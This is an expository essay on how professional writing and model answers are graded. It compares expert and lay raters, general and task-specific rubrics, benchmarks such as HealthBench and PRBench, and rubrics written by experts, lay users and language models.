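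The second experiment, on engineering design, gave mixed results. Fifteen professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated pictures of mousetraps. The engineering students' ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.52 with the engineers' and 0.96 with the psychology students'. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that engineering separates experts from beginners more sharply than fiction does. But first-year students have far less training than working English teachers, so the two experiments differ in the raters' training as well as the field. With only five mousetraps, a correlation of 0.52 is also compatible with almost anything from strong disagreement to near-perfect agreement.

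Partial expertise can also make graders more willing to defer to a model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to evaluate long answers to research questions, experts reviewed points on which they and a model grader had disagreed about relevance, and could keep their own answer or switch to the model's. Experts working outside their exact topic switched more often than specialists in the question. This may be sensible, since the model's explanation sometimes clarified a detail they didn't know. But an organisation that hires a tax lawyer to check a model's grades on employment memos may get less independent checking than it expects.

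### Taste or error

Lay readers may disagree with trained writers about fiction because they miss quality that the writers can see. The results for stylistic fidelity support this explanation, because the judges could compare the texts with the original. Before fine-tuning, kappa on this question was 0.58 among the writers and 0.10 among the lay readers, who had no significant preference. The judge who complained about Wallace's long sentences seems to have missed what made them appropriate. But lay readers did notice style, since they strongly favoured the fine-tuned imitations and their kappa on fidelity rose to 0.26.

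Alternatively, lay readers may want something different from fiction and be entitled to it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited them because expert writers don't always represent the people who buy books. Marco and colleagues doubt that a universal standard of good writing exists. Agreement among the expert writers doesn't prove them right, since they came from similar programmes and may have learned the same preferences there.

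Poetry offers a partial test. If lay readers were looking for the same quality as experts and simply made random mistakes, averaging enough of them would cancel the mistakes and bring the two groups together. Random mistakes lower the correlation between two groups' averages, but only to a ceiling of

√(reliability of group 1 × reliability of group 2)

Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier study of poems in which the novices' average rating had a reliability of 0.94 and the experts' had 0.83. With those reliabilities, the correlation between the two averages could have been as high as about 0.88, but it was 0.22. Random error therefore can't be the main explanation for the gap. As a group, the novices were consistently rating something other than what the experts were rating, though these figures don't show whether they had a different taste or a shared blind spot.

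For fiction, it may not matter much why expert and lay readers disagree. People usually read a story for the experience, and a reader who enjoyed a passage can't be mistaken about having enjoyed it. A publisher who wants to know what will sell should ask lay readers, while an editor looking for the next prizewinner has more reason to ask expert writers.

This defence of lay taste fails for the renewal memo. Suppose the manufacturer's manager prefers Memo G because it reads better, follows its advice to review the terms carefully, and misses the 30 June deadline, which the memo never mentions. She is the intended reader and her preference was sincere, but she wanted the memo to help her deal with the contract, and she would withdraw her preference once she learned about the missed deadline. She was wrong by her own standard, and she couldn't have detected the error from the memo alone. In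 other cases, the omission harms someone other than the reader. A nurse may find a discharge summary admirably clear, but the patient suffers because it leaves out a drug allergy.

Lay readers' taste still counts for part of the grade. If the manager can't follow Memo S, it is unclear to the person who has to use it, and a lawyer who finds it clear can't overrule her. A lawyer's preference for a certain style of memo may also be only a taste acquired in training. Expertise gives the lawyer authority on whether the memo is wrong about the contract or the law, or leaves out something the manager needs.

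The fiction experiments hardly address those points. Their instructions described in detail what each passage should contain, so the writers and models were mostly spared from choosing what to include, which is much of the work in a memo. The passages also made no claims that a client would act on. The writers' shift towards fine-tuned text shows that training on an author's books can remove the features that put experts off, but a model fine-tuned on a law firm's memos could learn the firm's style and still get the deadline wrong.

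The size of the split between experts and lay readers may also differ for workplace documents. It could be wider for memos, because lay graders lack facts as well as training, or narrower, because a deadline is less open to dispute than a narrator's voice. The writers' kappa of 0.41 is for short passages of literary prose, so experts' agreement on workplace documents needs to be measured separately.

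Novices' and engineers' ratings of how well each mousetrap would work had a correlation of 0.79, much higher than for overall creativity. This may offer some reassurance about practical work, but both groups judged from pictures, and nobody tested the traps.

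## General criteria against task-specific criteria

A grader can rank the same two memos in opposite orders when using different rubrics. The renewal memos show how this happens, but the calculation depends on how a checklist turns verdicts into a score.

### The checklist formula

Many rubrics for professional work assign points to each criterion. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn:

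score = (points for all criteria met) / (total of all positive points)

The formula in *Prosa*, which counts the criteria passed, is the special case in which every criterion is worth one point.

A criterion can also describe a fault and carry negative points. An answer with that fault loses points from the numerator of its score, while the denominator stays the same. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of finance and law questions from the company Scale AI, gives the example of a criterion that deducts points for discussing section 355 of the US tax code where it is irrelevant. An answer with enough faults scores below zero. A model's PRBench score is the average over all its answers, with a negative average counted as zero.

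### Scoring the two memos

A lay grader who rates the memos from 1 to 5 on five general criteria might produce these scores:

| General criterion | Memo G | Memo S |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
| Organisation | 5 | 4 |
| Tone | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness | 4 | 4 |
| Persuasiveness | 4 | 4 |
| **Total out of 25** | **23** | **20** |

With a checklist for this particular contract, the same grader would get a different result:

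| Task-specific criterion | Points | Memo G | Memo S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 30 June as the deadline for notice | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Puts the price rise at $24,000 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Explains the exclusivity clause | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Is readable | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **3** | **15** |

The lowest possible total on the general criteria is 5, because each scale starts at 1. If the scales started at 0, Memo G would have 18 points out of 20 and Memo S would have 15. Memo S therefore does equally well on both rubrics, while Memo G drops from 18 on the general criteria to 3 on the task-specific ones.

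The second rubric reverses the order of the memos because it lists things that a memo for this task must say. Its format and weights also differ from the first rubric's, but they don't cause the reversal. Turning the general criteria into yes-or-no questions would produce a tie, since both memos are reasonably clear, organised and so on. No set of positive weights could put Memo G ahead on the task-specific criteria, because Memo S meets the only one that Memo G meets, and three others.

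A lawyer using the general criteria could still notice that Memo G is empty, but the rubric limits how much this can lower the memo's score. If the lawyer cut its completeness score from 4 to 1, the lowest possible, Memo G would fall to 20 points and tie with Memo S. To put Memo S ahead, the lawyer would also have to mark Memo G down for persuasiveness, or for clarity or tone, even though both are fine.

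The checklist has a gap too, because it doesn't distinguish a wrong deadline from a missing one. Memo S would lose 5 points and score 10 whether it gave the deadline as 30 July or left it out. For the manufacturer, a wrong date could be worse than none. Adding a criterion that deducts another 5 points for a wrong deadline would lower the score to 5.

Negative points also complicate the choice of scale. To compare categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula, which measures how far an answer is above the worst possible score:

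normalised score = (points earned − lowest possible points) / (highest possible points − lowest possible points)

With the penalty for a wrong deadline, possible scores run from −5 to 20. Memo G's 3 points become (3 + 5)/25, or 32%, instead of 15%. A blank page would get 20%. The formula has the good purpose of making the result depend less on whether the rubric's author penalizes a problem or rewards its absence. But it also gives Memo G credit for not misstating a deadline it never mentions.

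### Four levels of detail

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested whether more specific criteria help a model grader to tell good answers from bad ones. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Several models from the Qwen family graded pairs of answers under four conditions:

- no criteria, only a request for one overall score
- five fixed criteria: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, awareness of context and following instructions
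- 37 criteria, each of which applied to many questions
- criteria that physicians had written for the particular question

When the grader had criteria, it judged them one at a time, yes or no, and added up the points. The test was whether the good answer scored higher.

Criteria written for each question gave the most accurate results, and both these and the 37 shared criteria did better than no criteria. Dhole doesn't claim that the five fixed criteria also did better than none. Graders often found that the good and bad answers both met the fixed criteria, which left many pairs tied. The two memos would also tie if the general scales became yes-or-no questions.

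Dhole's method of producing the weak answers probably favoured the specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers. A Qwen model wrote the weak ones by answering the same question while following criteria that belonged to other, randomly chosen questions. A model answering someone in labour might thus have been following criteria about a child's rash. Such an answer covers the wrong things, which is the kind of error that criteria written for the question detect. The experiment provides less evidence about how well specific criteria detect an answer that covers the right things but gets one of them wrong.

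The number of criteria changed along with their specificity. Five yes-or-no criteria of equal weight allow only six different totals, so even well-chosen criteria are likely to produce ties. Some of the advantage of the longer lists may come simply from producing fewer ties.

### How three benchmarks write their criteria

HealthBench and PRBench both contain thousands of task-specific criteria. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark from Nvidia, has more criteria per task.

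| | HealthBench | PRBench | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Health | Finance, law | Physics, chemistry, finance, consulting |
| Tasks | 5,000 | 1,100 | 80 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 | 2,448 |
| Average per task | About 10 | About 18 | About 31 |
| People who contributed | 262 physicians | 182 professionals | 38 professionals |
| Points per criterion | Positive or negative | −10 to +10, never 0 | 1 to 4 |

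Dhole reproduces one of the HealthBench rubrics in full. The user is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric has 14 criteria. An answer earns 10 points for advising the user to work with the staff to arrange immediate transport to an emergency facility. It loses 10 points for suggesting manoeuvres that a person in labour could never perform on herself. A grader using a general criterion such as accuracy might miss this fault, because the manoeuvres are real obstetric techniques and the advice is wrong only for this reader.

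For PRBench, lawyers and finance professionals wrote questions that they or their clients would ask, then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each. Each criterion had to be correct, test only one thing, be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict, and contain all the information needed to apply it. Together, the criteria had to cover everything in a perfect answer without counting anything twice. The experts placed each criterion in one of six bands, from "critically important" (8 to 10 points) to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10), before choosing its points.

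A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and a program checked the criteria against the rules. Finally, experts marked each criterion in tasks they had not written as justified or not, and found 93.9% justified. With about 18 criteria per task, that leaves roughly one disputed criterion per task. This final check was easier to satisfy than the rule about covering everything, because experts judged only the criteria in front of them, and missing criteria are hard to notice.

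ProfBench's writers spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, without help from language models. They justified each criterion in writing, and a reviewer recommended keeping or improving it and commented on the whole list. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so even well-qualified writers seldom get a long list right on the first attempt.

Of ProfBench's criteria, 62.9% check the answer's reasoning, 34.1% check whether it includes particular information, and only 3.0% concern style, so Memo G's strengths would hardly count. But not every criterion written by experts is specific. One task asks for an investment memo on a body that raises money on capital markets for vaccination. One criterion requires the memo to mention that a breach of the body's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating, which takes some knowledge of the case. Another requires it to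 call vaccines one of the most successful and cost-effective health investments in the world, which almost any polished text about vaccination would do.

Specific criteria also do not guarantee that graders will agree. When two experts applied PRBench's criteria to answers from two models, their average kappa was 0.59, a moderate level of agreement. For ProfBench, a version of kappa for several graders was 0.91. Some of PRBench's criteria still require graders to judge whether an answer "correctly defines" or "explains" something, and experts can differ on what counts as an explanation.

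### What the scores mean

At PRBench's launch in November 2025, the best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the tasks, they were 0.39 and 0.37. Also in 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.9% on ProfBench and 67.2% on HealthBench. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models, but comparable later scores are scarce. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a length-adjusted score of 33.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the hard part of HealthBench in June 2026. *Prbench Legal* (2026), from AnotherWrapper's price-comparison site, lists 57.6% for Qwen3.8 Max, but it is unclear whether this covers all the legal tasks or only the hard ones.

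When Dhole had a small Qwen model grade the physicians' own answers on the physicians' criteria, they averaged 0.37, so a score of 0.37 doesn't mean that an answer is 37% as good as an expert's. The criteria evidently describe more than a competent professional would put in one reply. Low scores on the hard parts of a benchmark need particular care. Akyürek and colleagues chose the hard tasks by taking those on which models scored lowest, which selects both difficult questions and any with unreasonable criteria.

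Models may beat the physicians' average partly by writing more, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing GPT-5's verbosity setting. Answers 31% shorter than usual scored 3.0 points lower, and answers 32% longer scored 1.1 points higher. OpenAI's o3 scored 61.4% with answers of about 4,200 characters, while the small GPT-5 nano scored 50.1% with answers more than twice as long. Length therefore helped far less than it did with Wu and Aji's crowd graders, who rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. Still, ProfBench has no negative points, so it does not penalize padding.

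### Finer is not the same as more specific

Even if criteria for one task work better than criteria for all tasks, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, provides evidence against dividing them further. It compares several ways of giving a rubric to a model grader. In the simplest, the single-rubric method, the grader reads the whole rubric in one prompt and returns one score. In criteria decomposition, a model first splits the rubric into a tree of criteria and sub-criteria, and an algorithm then adjusts their weights to fit artificial examples.

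Dev and colleagues tested decomposition on two of their four benchmarks. One contains school essays that experts scored from 1 to 6, and the other contains models' responses to harmful requests, which people graded by whether the model complied. The table shows each grader's average distance from the human score, as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

| Model grader | Essays, single rubric | Essays, decomposed | Harmful requests, single rubric | Harmful requests, decomposed |
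|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

Dividing the rubric increased the error in every case, slightly for GPT-4.1 on essays and greatly on harmful requests. The graders Dev and colleagues tested are all superseded models, and none is a reasoning model, so current graders might handle a divided rubric better.

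On the other two benchmarks, both in biology, Dev and colleagues compared the single rubric with checking each item on a list in a separate prompt and adding up the verdicts. The single rubric had the lower error with all five models when grading an AI agent's attempts to order DNA. For written answers to 48 biology questions, separate checks cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and also helped the two mini models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole list in one prompt. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

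The report's headline result is that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction is relative to weaker model graders that also used the single-rubric method, so it mainly shows that stronger models grade more accurately. It does not measure the benefit of a simpler rubric.

The results also provide little evidence about general versus task-specific criteria, because a single rubric can be highly specific and a decomposed one can be entirely general. For the biology questions, doctoral-level biologists had written a single rubric with up to 22 items for each question. In contrast, splitting "the memo is complete" into "the memo covers the main points" and "the memo supports each point" gives the grader two criteria, but neither mentions 30 June, so Memo G could pass both. The single-rubric method may also have had an advantage, because the experts had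 used the undivided rubrics to set the scores that the model graders were meant to match.

Extra detail can increase grading error even when the rubric is not split into separate criteria. Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite each rubric with more explicit rules, examples and a persona for the grader. The error hardly changed for most models on essays, but it rose above 43% for all five on harmful requests.

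A specific rubric does not make lay graders grade like experts, either. Three research assistants with at most introductory college biology used the biologists' lists to grade the 48 biology answers. Their average error was 18.7% of the scale, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4.1. They did not grade the answers without the lists, so it is unclear how much the lists helped them.

### Merits the author did not foresee

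A task-specific rubric rewards only what its author thought of. Suppose a third memo points out that the manufacturer could accept the price rise in exchange for dropping the exclusivity clause. This suggestion might be the most useful one in any of the memos, but it earns no extra points on the checklist. A lawyer using general criteria could reward it under persuasiveness.

PRBench's sample task shows the problem. A user asks how a bank can keep its reserves of easily sold assets above the legal minimum during a market shock without selling assets in a hurry. One criterion gives 10 points for naming all four specified steps, such as same-day secured borrowing and exchanging collateral for safer assets. An answer that names three of them and adds a sound alternative gets none of the 10 points. Requiring four steps in one criterion also fits poorly with PRBench's rule that each criterion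 should test a single thing.

PRBench has a category for "supplemental insight", meaning relevant information beyond the main question, but its criteria also list the specific insights in advance. A rubric author could instead add an open criterion, such as "raises any other point that would change the decision". The third memo would then get the credit it deserves, but only from a grader who knew enough about supply contracts to recognise a good point. The checklist was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

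### Weights

Memo G can't outscore Memo S, whatever positive number of points each criterion is worth, but when each of two memos has something the other lacks, their order depends on the weights. A hypothetical Memo E that explains the exclusivity clause, makes a clear recommendation and is readable, but omits the deadline and the cost, would score 11 out of 20, behind Memo S with 15. If the clause were worth 10 points instead of 5, Memo E would score 16 out of 25 and Memo S would still have 15. The right weight for the clause depends on the manufacturer's business, for example on whether it already buys from a second supplier.

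Overlapping criteria give extra weight to the idea they share, without anyone deciding that they should. In the HealthBench rubric about labour, nine criteria carry positive points, for a total of 75. Four of them, worth 37 points, concern getting help or moving to a better-equipped facility, and an answer that fails to advise this loses another 10. One piece of advice can therefore make a difference of 47 points. It may well deserve that much, since it is the most important thing to tell the user, but nobody had to decide on the total. Dhole warns that rubrics written by models often count the same idea twice, and this physician-written rubric does too.

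Two criteria in the same rubric nearly contradict each other. One gives 7 points for telling the user that light pressure, among other things, may help in a prolonged labour, and the other deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. If the physicians had the same technique in mind, an answer that meets the first criterion could also trigger the second and lose 3 points overall.

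Adding up points also lets minor merits make up for a fatal flaw. PRBench describes critically detrimental errors as ones that make an answer fundamentally invalid, but deducts at most 10 points for each. The first seven criteria in the sample task are worth 61 points, so an answer that met all seven but contained one such error would still keep at least 51 of them. A rubric could avoid this by capping the score, for example at 5 out of 20 for any memo with a wrong deadline.

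Averaging over tasks hides failures in a similar way. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average performance, and models remained unreliable in emergencies.

### Where general criteria are useful

The school essays in the RAND study answered different assignments, but experts scored them all on one general scale. With a general scale, a teacher can compare essays on different subjects or follow one pupil's writing over a year. A score of 15 out of 20 on the renewal checklist isn't comparable to 15 out of 20 on a lease checklist, because one checklist may be harder than the other.

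Teachers can also show pupils general criteria before they write. A pupil can use "Support each claim with evidence" to improve the next essay as well as this one. A task-specific criterion would often give away the answer. A trainee lawyer who saw the renewal checklist in advance could score well by copying out 30 June and $24,000, without opening the contract or learning to find a deadline.

General criteria are also cheaper. ProfBench's 80 tasks took 10 to 20 hours of professional time each, or 800 to 1,600 hours in total. An organisation that grades thousands of different memos a year can't pay for that. It needs either general criteria and graders who know enough to apply them well, or a cheaper way to write task-specific criteria.

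## Who writes the criteria: experts, lay users or models

A task-specific rubric supplies knowledge that a lay grader lacks, so its quality depends on what its author knows. A lawyer can write the renewal checklist once, and graders can reuse it for any number of memos on the same contract. An organisation whose tasks are always new needs a new rubric for each one, so it may need a cheaper author, who may not know what to include.

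Mistakes by the person who writes the criteria also spread to the graders. A lawyer who misreads the deadline while grading Memo S gets one grade wrong. If the lawyer writes the wrong date, 30 July, into the checklist, every grader will mark Memo S down for giving the correct date. The graders will also agree with each other, so a reliability test won't reveal the mistake.

### Criteria from three kinds of author

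*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from ten domain experts, ten lay users and five language models. The experts were dietitians and maths teachers, and the lay users had previously received help from a dietitian or a tutor. All three groups wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then revised them or added more after seeing three model answers. The researchers first posted the study in 2024, and newer models have since replaced all five that they tested.

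The table paraphrases some of the criteria.

| Task | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast advice | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the cereal's added sugar and its possible effects |
| Diet with Crohn's disease | Set the daily fluid goal, in ounces, at half the person's weight in pounds | Explain what Crohn's disease is and what it does | Give clear, actionable advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with the disease |
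| Explaining quadratic equations | Include the standard form, ax² + bx + c | Begin with a short introduction | State the quadratic formula correctly |

A lay grader could check an answer against the dietitian's fluid rule with a calculator. The model's criterion for the same task names the patient but nothing she should eat or drink, so a polished but vague answer could pass. However, the study didn't test whether the experts' criteria were correct, and another dietitian might set a different fluid goal.

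Lay users paid more attention to layout, plain language and cost. They also asked for things experts can easily overlook, such as an explanation of the disease. The division wasn't fixed, however. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable until they had read some answers, and then wrote or revised an average of 4.2.

Before seeing any answers, the models wrote an average of 10.0 criteria about dietary information, roughly twice as many as the dietitians or the lay users. But the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria requiring the answer to ask follow-up questions, while the lay users and models wrote none at that stage. A request for advice gives little hint that a good reply may begin with questions, so whoever writes the criteria has to know this already.

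Szymanski and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models stayed so close to the prompt. The researchers gave each model one short instruction, with no reference material or request to work in stages, and language models tend to anchor on the text they are given. A model that had the renewal contract as well as the request for a memo might well have listed the 30 June deadline.

The second stage of the study shows the anchoring more clearly. After reading an answer that multiplied both sides of an equation by 4, one model added a criterion requiring the answer to identify that step. An answer will naturally pass a criterion copied from it. People borrowed from the answers too, but they also reacted to faults. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added a criterion excluding them, while the models didn't flag the problem.

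Sometimes a model's criterion contradicted an expert's. For a task about giving a pupil hints, one teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step so that the pupil could attempt the rest. A model added a criterion requiring a step-by-step breakdown of what came next, so a grader using it would have marked down an answer that stopped where the teacher wanted.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any answers, and bringing them back later to look for errors and omissions if the budget allows. Because the criteria came from so few writers, the study is better evidence of what kinds of criteria people and models write than of how often they write each kind. It also didn't test whose criteria produce better grades.

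### The same graders with different rubrics

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that with 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections, each labelled with the answer people had preferred. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task from the instruction alone. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields. That background suits the coding tasks but doesn't make them equivalent to HealthBench's physicians.

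Accuracy here is the percentage of pairs in which a grader picks the answer that the human label favours, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers had two people and Google's Gemini grade a random sample of 100 pairs with both kinds of rubric. Gemini had also written the generated rubrics.

| Grader | Human-written rubrics | Generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

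People grading with human-written rubrics reached 92.0%, which is the human baseline. Switching to generated rubrics lowered the result by 31 points for people and 29 for Gemini. Replacing people with Gemini lowered it by only 9 points with human-written rubrics and 7 with generated ones. In this test, changing who wrote the rubric had more than three times the effect of changing the grader.

With a sample of 100 pairs, the figures for generated rubrics have a margin of error of about 10 points. Gemini's 54.0% is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and the difference between 54.0% and 61.0% could be due to chance. The differences between the two kinds of rubric are far too large to be due to chance. There is no figure for people grading without a rubric, so it isn't clear whether the generated criteria made their grading less accurate or just didn't improve it.

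The gap also appears across the full benchmark. Seven models reached between 46.7% and 60.4% when each wrote its own rubrics, and between 73.4% and 85.3% with the human-written ones. The strongest of them, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, are no longer current. Generating more criteria didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% however many criteria it sampled, but reached 75.4% with two drawn at random from the human-written rubric.

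One of the tasks shows what the generated rubrics missed. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, while the generated rubric checks the arithmetic. Under the generated rubric, an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total passed, while the answer that asked for the rate failed because it gave no number. The important criterion concerned information missing from the prompt, as with the dietitians' follow-up questions.

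The gap was widest on safety tasks, where the better answer is often a refusal. Gemini 3 Flash chose the better response in 25.3% of safety pairs when it used criteria generated by one method, and in 91.3% when it used human-written criteria. A refusal fails nearly every item of a rubric that lists everything the user requested. Safety tasks make up only 7% of the benchmark, so they account for less than 5 points of the overall 27-point gap.

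Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult pairs, those with complicated instructions, faulty reasoning, or a worse answer that was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, some model graders did worse than guessing, including DeepSeek-V3.2 at 38.8%. The benefit of a human-written rubric may be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the longer and tidier answer is more often the better one.

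### Revising an answer to pass the rubric

Developers use rubrics to pick the better of two existing answers. They also use them as targets, training a model or revising its drafts until the score rises. For a generated rubric to work as a target, changing an answer to pass it should also make the answer better by an expert's standard.

Skalnes and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 105 HealthBench questions that already had physicians' rubrics. They call the method interventional transfer, and it has four steps:

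1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answers a question.
2. Another model, which sees only the question, writes a rubric for it.
3. GPT-5.6 Terra edits its answer, changing as little as possible, so that it passes every criterion in the generated rubric.
4. A model grader scores the original and edited answers on the physicians' rubric.

The result is the net share of previously missed expert criteria that the edited answers meet:

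transfer = (expert criteria met after − expert criteria met before) / (expert criteria missed before)

Suppose the physicians' rubric has ten criteria and the original answer meets six. If the edited answer meets two of the four unmet criteria but no longer meets one of the original six, the total rises to seven. Transfer is (7 − 6)/4, or 25%. An edit that adds useful facts and removes equally useful ones would score zero.

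Rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, produced no gain, while those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced a gain of 11%. Rubrics from DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. The small gains are more disappointing because the edits made the answers nearly 50% longer on average, and longer answers tend to score higher on a checklist.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, editing answers until they failed every criterion in the generated rubric. After the edits, the answers failed 55 to 70% of the expert criteria they had originally met. Some of these failures are unsurprising, since the edited answers averaged only 42% of their original length, and an answer missing most of its text will fail almost any rubric.

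Smaller edits give a fairer comparison. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited answers to fail one generated criterion they had previously passed, the answers kept about 92% of their length, but roughly half of the edits also caused the answer to fail at least one expert criterion. When the model edited answers to pass one generated criterion they had previously failed, 82% to 87% of the edits didn't help the answer pass any more expert criteria. The generated rubrics were therefore much more useful for detecting that an answer had become worse than for finding ways to improve it. A company could use one to check that an update hasn't damaged its drafting tool, but would have little reason to train the tool on it.

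A likely reason is that good answers already contain the obvious points. Physicians and models both list those points, so removing one lowers the score on both rubrics. The points still missing from the answers are less obvious, and physicians and models list different ones. Skalnes and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The model-generated criteria that answers already met were closer in meaning to the physicians' criteria than the model-generated criteria that answers missed.

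The physicians' rubrics are an imperfect standard as well, since they reward only what the physicians foresaw. Editing answers to pass the physicians' rubrics also barely raised their scores on the model-generated rubrics, so the two sets reward different improvements. Preferring the physicians' rubrics still depends on trusting their knowledge of what patients need.

### Why overlap between rubrics is a poor guide

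An easier way to judge a generated rubric is to compare its criteria with an expert's. In the method that Skalnes and colleagues took from Dhole, a model rates the similarity of each pair of criteria from 0 to 9, and the researchers divide these ratings by 9. Precision, *P*, is the average rating of each generated criterion's closest match in the expert rubric. Recall, *R*, is the same average for the expert criteria. The two combine into one number:

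F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

All three models' rubrics scored about 0.5 for overlap, within roughly 0.04 of each other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher than Opus 5, although Opus 5's rubrics produced the largest gain on the physicians' criteria. Someone choosing between the models by overlap would have had little sign that one model's rubrics produced no improvement.

The F1 score also depends on the matching model's standard for similarity. When the researchers required one criterion to logically imply the other, F1 fell to as low as 0.1 for the same rubrics.

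The renewal memo shows how criteria that look alike can produce different grades. "States the deadline for notice" and "gives 30 June as the deadline for notice" are nearly identical in wording and subject, but a memo that gives 30 July passes the first and fails the second. "Tells the manufacturer the last day on which it can act" shares few words with either, but a grader with the contract could use it to catch the wrong date. If every memo gives the right date, though, all three criteria produce the same grades.

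Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test, under which two criteria matched only if they accepted and rejected practically the same answers. They report that between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria, depending on the method, matched nothing in the human-written rubric. They call these criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because the term would also cover a sensible point that the annotators left out. Their accuracy figures are better evidence against the generated rubrics, because they measure how accurate graders are when using those rubrics.

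### Recovering criteria from comments

Experts often find it hard to state their criteria in the abstract, but many comment on drafts every day. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to infer those criteria from such comments. A model reads documents with experts' margin comments and drafts a rubric that would explain the comments. It then uses the rubric to predict what the expert said about each highlighted passage. Another model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment, and the errors guide a revision of the rubric. After ten rounds, the researchers choose the version that worked best on a separate set of documents and test it on new ones.

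Across nine tasks, the average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 after ten rounds of refinement. Most of the improvement came from having a rubric at all.

Only two of the tasks used comments written by people. On research proposals, the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42, which is within the variation between repeated runs. On student essays, it rose from 7.98 to 8.71, but showing the model three similar past comments already gave 8.39. The gains were much larger on the other seven tasks, where the average rose from about 2.2 to 4.6. A model had written the comments for those tasks from an existing rubric, so the criteria to recover were more consistent than those of real reviewers. A model also did all the scoring.

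The researchers also had a model use the learned rubrics to revise deliberately poor drafts on six of the artificial tasks. After three rounds, the drafts met an average of 4.30 more criteria from the original expert rubrics, compared with 3.41 more when the model revised without any rubric. The learned rubrics therefore accounted for less than one of the added criteria per draft, and most of the improvement came from asking a capable model to revise a bad text.

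The method also recovers fairly general criteria. One reviewer wrote all the comments on the research proposals, and the resulting refined rubric penalizes claims without citations, overly broad research questions and methods without enough detail. These criteria would suit almost any proposal, and they reflect one person's habits. A law firm could similarly learn from its partners' comments that every renewal memo should give the deadline for notice, but someone would still have to read the particular contract to find that the deadline is 30 June.

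### Experts' conditions in a model's draft

An expert can also supply the knowledge and leave most of the writing to a model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, did this for a benchmark of 15 open research problems in which AI agents must produce a follow-up to an existing scientific paper. Nobody has published the follow-up, so there is no reference answer to grade against. Ten scientists each proposed one or more directions from their own work and stated the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 then drafted the task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists reviewed and edited them.

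Each problem has one rubric for what the new paper must establish and another for its honesty, such as whether the reported numbers match the recorded results. Both consist of detailed questions for a model grader to answer. The scientists didn't have to write every question, but they had to know what would count as success in plasma physics or quantum computing. Opus 5 had that information before it began drafting, unlike the models that wrote rubrics from a question alone.

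The scientists made 112 edits, or between seven and eight per problem, which suggests they read the drafts with some care. The final rubrics may still be incomplete, because missing criteria are hard to notice. Reading a draft may also narrow an expert's thinking, as reading model answers seems to have done to some of the people who wrote criteria in Szymanski and colleagues' study.

A more direct check is to have experts criticise some finished texts in their own words, without looking at the rubric, and count how many of their criticisms it covers:

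coverage = (criticisms that match a criterion) / (all criticisms)

If a lawyer makes five criticisms of the renewal memos and three match items on the checklist, coverage is 60%. The two unmatched criticisms show what to add to the checklist. This check starts from faults an expert noticed in real work, unlike a comparison with another rubric.

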